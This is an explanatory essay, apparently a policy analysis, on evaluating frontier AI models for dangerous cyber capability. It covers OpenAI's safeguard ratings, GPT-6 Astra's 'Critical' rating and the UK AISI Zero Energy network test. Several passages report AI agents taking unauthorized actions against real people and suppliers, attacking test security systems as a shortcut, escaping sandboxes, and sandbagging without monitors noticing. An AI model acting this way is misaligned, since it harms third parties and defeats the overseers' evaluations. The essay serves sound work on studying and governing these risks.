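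A vague clause on elicitation would be hard to enforce under either system. If a company promises "appropriate" elicitation and spends a week on it, a regulator would struggle to prove that a week was too short.

### OpenAI's scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI once had something close to paired records. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories, once before safeguards and once after. Longterm Wiki lists the categories as cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

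The rating before safeguards was meant to describe the worst known case, so evaluators could tailor prompts to the danger in question and fine-tune a version of the model for that kind of misuse. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. If safeguards lowered a model's rating from "high" to "medium", OpenAI could release it, and the two ratings would show how much OpenAI was relying on its safeguards.

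However, the second rating wasn't a record of default behavior. Safeguards have to withstand people trying to defeat them, so testing them also takes effort. A model that refuses every plainly worded request may comply with the tenth disguised one. A rating after safeguards means little unless the evaluators also report how hard they tried to get past them.

The April 2025 framework dropped the double ratings. It keeps only the levels "High" and "Critical", which apply to the model's capability, and a separate report covers the safeguards. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists capabilities and safeguards as separate parts.

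The new arrangement stops companies from lowering a model's capability level by adding a filter, but readers can no longer see both results on one scale. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Outsiders can't combine that judgment with the "Critical" level to work out how much risk remains.

### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated "Critical"

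A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a novel kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets, which are targets whose owners have deliberately made them difficult to attack. Neither condition sets a trigger score, so OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many", "hardened" and "novel".

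OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, a model it was still testing. It had already begun to tighten its controls in case the model was that capable, which works like a safety margin.

By 1 September OpenAI was sure enough to assign the rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence, from benchmarks and from experts. Because Astra might have seen some of the ExploitBench material in training, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned these into working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. The experts watched Astra break out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to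 full control.

OpenAI says the benchmark results reflect the access it gives approved security workers through the Daybreak Blue program, not the default product. So it used a record of Astra's performance with raised access to decide that Astra had crossed the danger threshold.

Because of the decision, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It encrypted its stored copies of the model and began to monitor all internal use that involved tools. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. These burdens are considerable if the rating was a false alarm, but OpenAI can relax most of the measures later.

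### The December 2026 test on Zero Energy

The best outside evidence on the rating so far is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which describes a test on the hardest simulated network the institute has built. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own.

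The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These are the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
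| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. By the same reasoning that applies to a row of failures, twelve successes in a row are compatible with the model having a true success rate as low as 78%, but the difference between that and 100% hardly matters for a threshold decision.

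The conditions matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of them, and they don't all push the result in the same direction:

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Hacking safeguards switched off | Result is higher than a user of the public version would get |
| Automated defenses, but no security team responding | Result is higher than on a closely watched network |
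| Extra access to internal systems at the start, by mistake | Result is higher than for an attacker starting outside |
| No internet access | Result may be lower than a real attacker's |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |

The extra access came from a configuration error. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as if an attacker had already gained a foothold in the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts from outside the network separately from starts with a foothold.

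OpenAI published its "Critical" ratings for both Astra models before the test results came out, and AISI concluded that the results support them. The test bears mainly on the second of OpenAI's two conditions, a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its simulated networks before.

The configuration error weakens this evidence, because an attack that starts from a foothold isn't quite "end-to-end". The test is strong evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one. OpenAI's browser experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Opening a single web file was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer, and real attackers often get their foothold by persuading somebody to open a file.

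The security company Irregular, another outside tester, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", or one may have got more out of the model than the other. Astra also barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests of evading detection, 52% to 51%. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so a live network with good defenders could be much harder for Astra than its perfect score in AISI's test suggests.

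That still doesn't justify reversing the rating, because OpenAI's conditions concern the attack itself and don't require a model to escape notice. Many organizations have nobody watching their networks at night, and a threshold based only on the best-defended targets would leave them out.

### What the default record is good for

Evaluators need to observe a model under realistic conditions, without trying to elicit dangerous behavior, to learn how often it causes harm when nobody asked it to, because a ceiling doesn't measure that frequency.

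OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much more capable of a harmful attack than Sol, but it seems less likely to misbehave during ordinary programming. Someone who had only the ceilings would expect Astra to misbehave more.

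However, results of this kind depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI also gave the two models very hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems was a tempting shortcut. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in September 2026 AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A single default score for "accidents" would hide this disagreement.

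The public product isn't always the right default for assessing accidents either. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI hacking test took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the companies' hacking filters. It told CyberScoop that these conditions don't match how the public gets the models, but they were normal for AISI's own testing. A developer's staff may work with similarly unprotected versions every day, so an assessment of accidents should include a default record for internal use.

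Default records also help estimate casual misuse. Most people who ask a model for something harmful type a request into the public product and give up if it refuses, unlike a skilled attacker who can make 100 attempts. The share of these casual requests that succeed is a fair estimate of how much casual misuse to expect.

Safeguards need a harder test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% shouldn't be treated as each trick's chance of working and compounded over repeated attempts, because some tricks may work every time and others never. The system card therefore also includes a test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is the 100-attempt example from the defender's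 side, and a company could set a passing score on it before release.

### How a developer could use the default to escape a threshold

The objection to using default records at all in these decisions is that a developer could choose them whenever they are convenient. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of dangerous tasks with its safeguards off and 1% with them on. The developer reports the 1%, declares the model below the threshold and concludes that it doesn't need the safeguards that the framework requires for models above the threshold. This argument is circular because the safeguards produced the low score. The developer could later loosen them to please customers without breaking any rule.

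A model can also have more than one default. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and looser ones to approved security workers. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to a small group of those workers. A developer could truthfully describe the strictest of these defaults as the model's behavior in ordinary use.

The best protection is to fix the role of each record before anyone runs the test. The ceiling measured with safeguards off should determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the results of an attack on the full system with safeguards on should determine whether the company can release it. The default record can add to the company's duties, for instance if the model causes accidents at a modest level of ability, but it should never overturn a ceiling result that shows the model has crossed the threshold.

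A model kept on secure, monitored servers is less dangerous than the same model with its weights published. Some developers may object that this approach ignores that difference, but the second step accounts for it. A developer that publishes the weights would report the same capability level as one that doesn't, but it couldn't count filters or account bans as safeguards, because users could remove or avoid them.

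A low measured ceiling also needs more scrutiny than it used to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors noticing, though only after testers told it to. OpenAI has seen this mostly under such artificial conditions. But if a model of this class scored just below a threshold, its written reasoning alone wouldn't show that it had tried its best.

### Can ceilings from different labs trigger one threshold?

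If a regulator set one threshold for every company, labs would have a reason to test less, because a measured ceiling depends on elicitation effort as well as on the model. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and two labs have equally capable models. One lab spends six months on elicitation and reaches 24%, while the other spends two weeks and reaches 12%. Only the lab that tested more thoroughly would have to pay for safeguards.

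Unequal elicitation effort matters much less when a score is above the threshold, because a measured ceiling is a lower bound on what the model can do. Astra's successes on Zero Energy would count under any system of thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures wouldn't show that it is below a threshold, because AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Labs can therefore share a threshold for declaring a model dangerous, as long as they agree on the test and on what counts as a success. A regulator has to examine the elicitation effort before accepting that a model is below the threshold.

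One way to do this is to add a larger safety margin to results from less thorough testing. Suppose past retests show that a second team typically adds up to 3 points to the result of a six-month effort and up to 10 points to that of a two-week effort. A lab that reached 14% after six months would get an adjusted figure of 17% and stay below the 20% trigger. A lab that reached 12% after two weeks would get 22% and have to add safeguards or do more testing. Labs would then have a reason to test more thoroughly. The scheme needs a record of such retests, and few exist.

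A common outside tester could reduce the differences, as AISI does by giving every model the same token limit on The Last Ones. But equal limits don't guarantee equal elicitation. The Decoder reported that when AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, it warned that it may have slightly underestimated the open models because nobody had tuned them for its tests. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so a regulator should be especially careful about using such a score to clear one.

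Unequal ceilings also cause a problem when companies judge their own risk against their competitors'. The framework study found that several do, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. A lab with a mediocre elicitation team could argue that releasing its model adds no danger because the model scores much lower than a rival's thoroughly tested one. Both scores might be honest, but the gap would mostly reflect how much effort each lab had put into elicitation.
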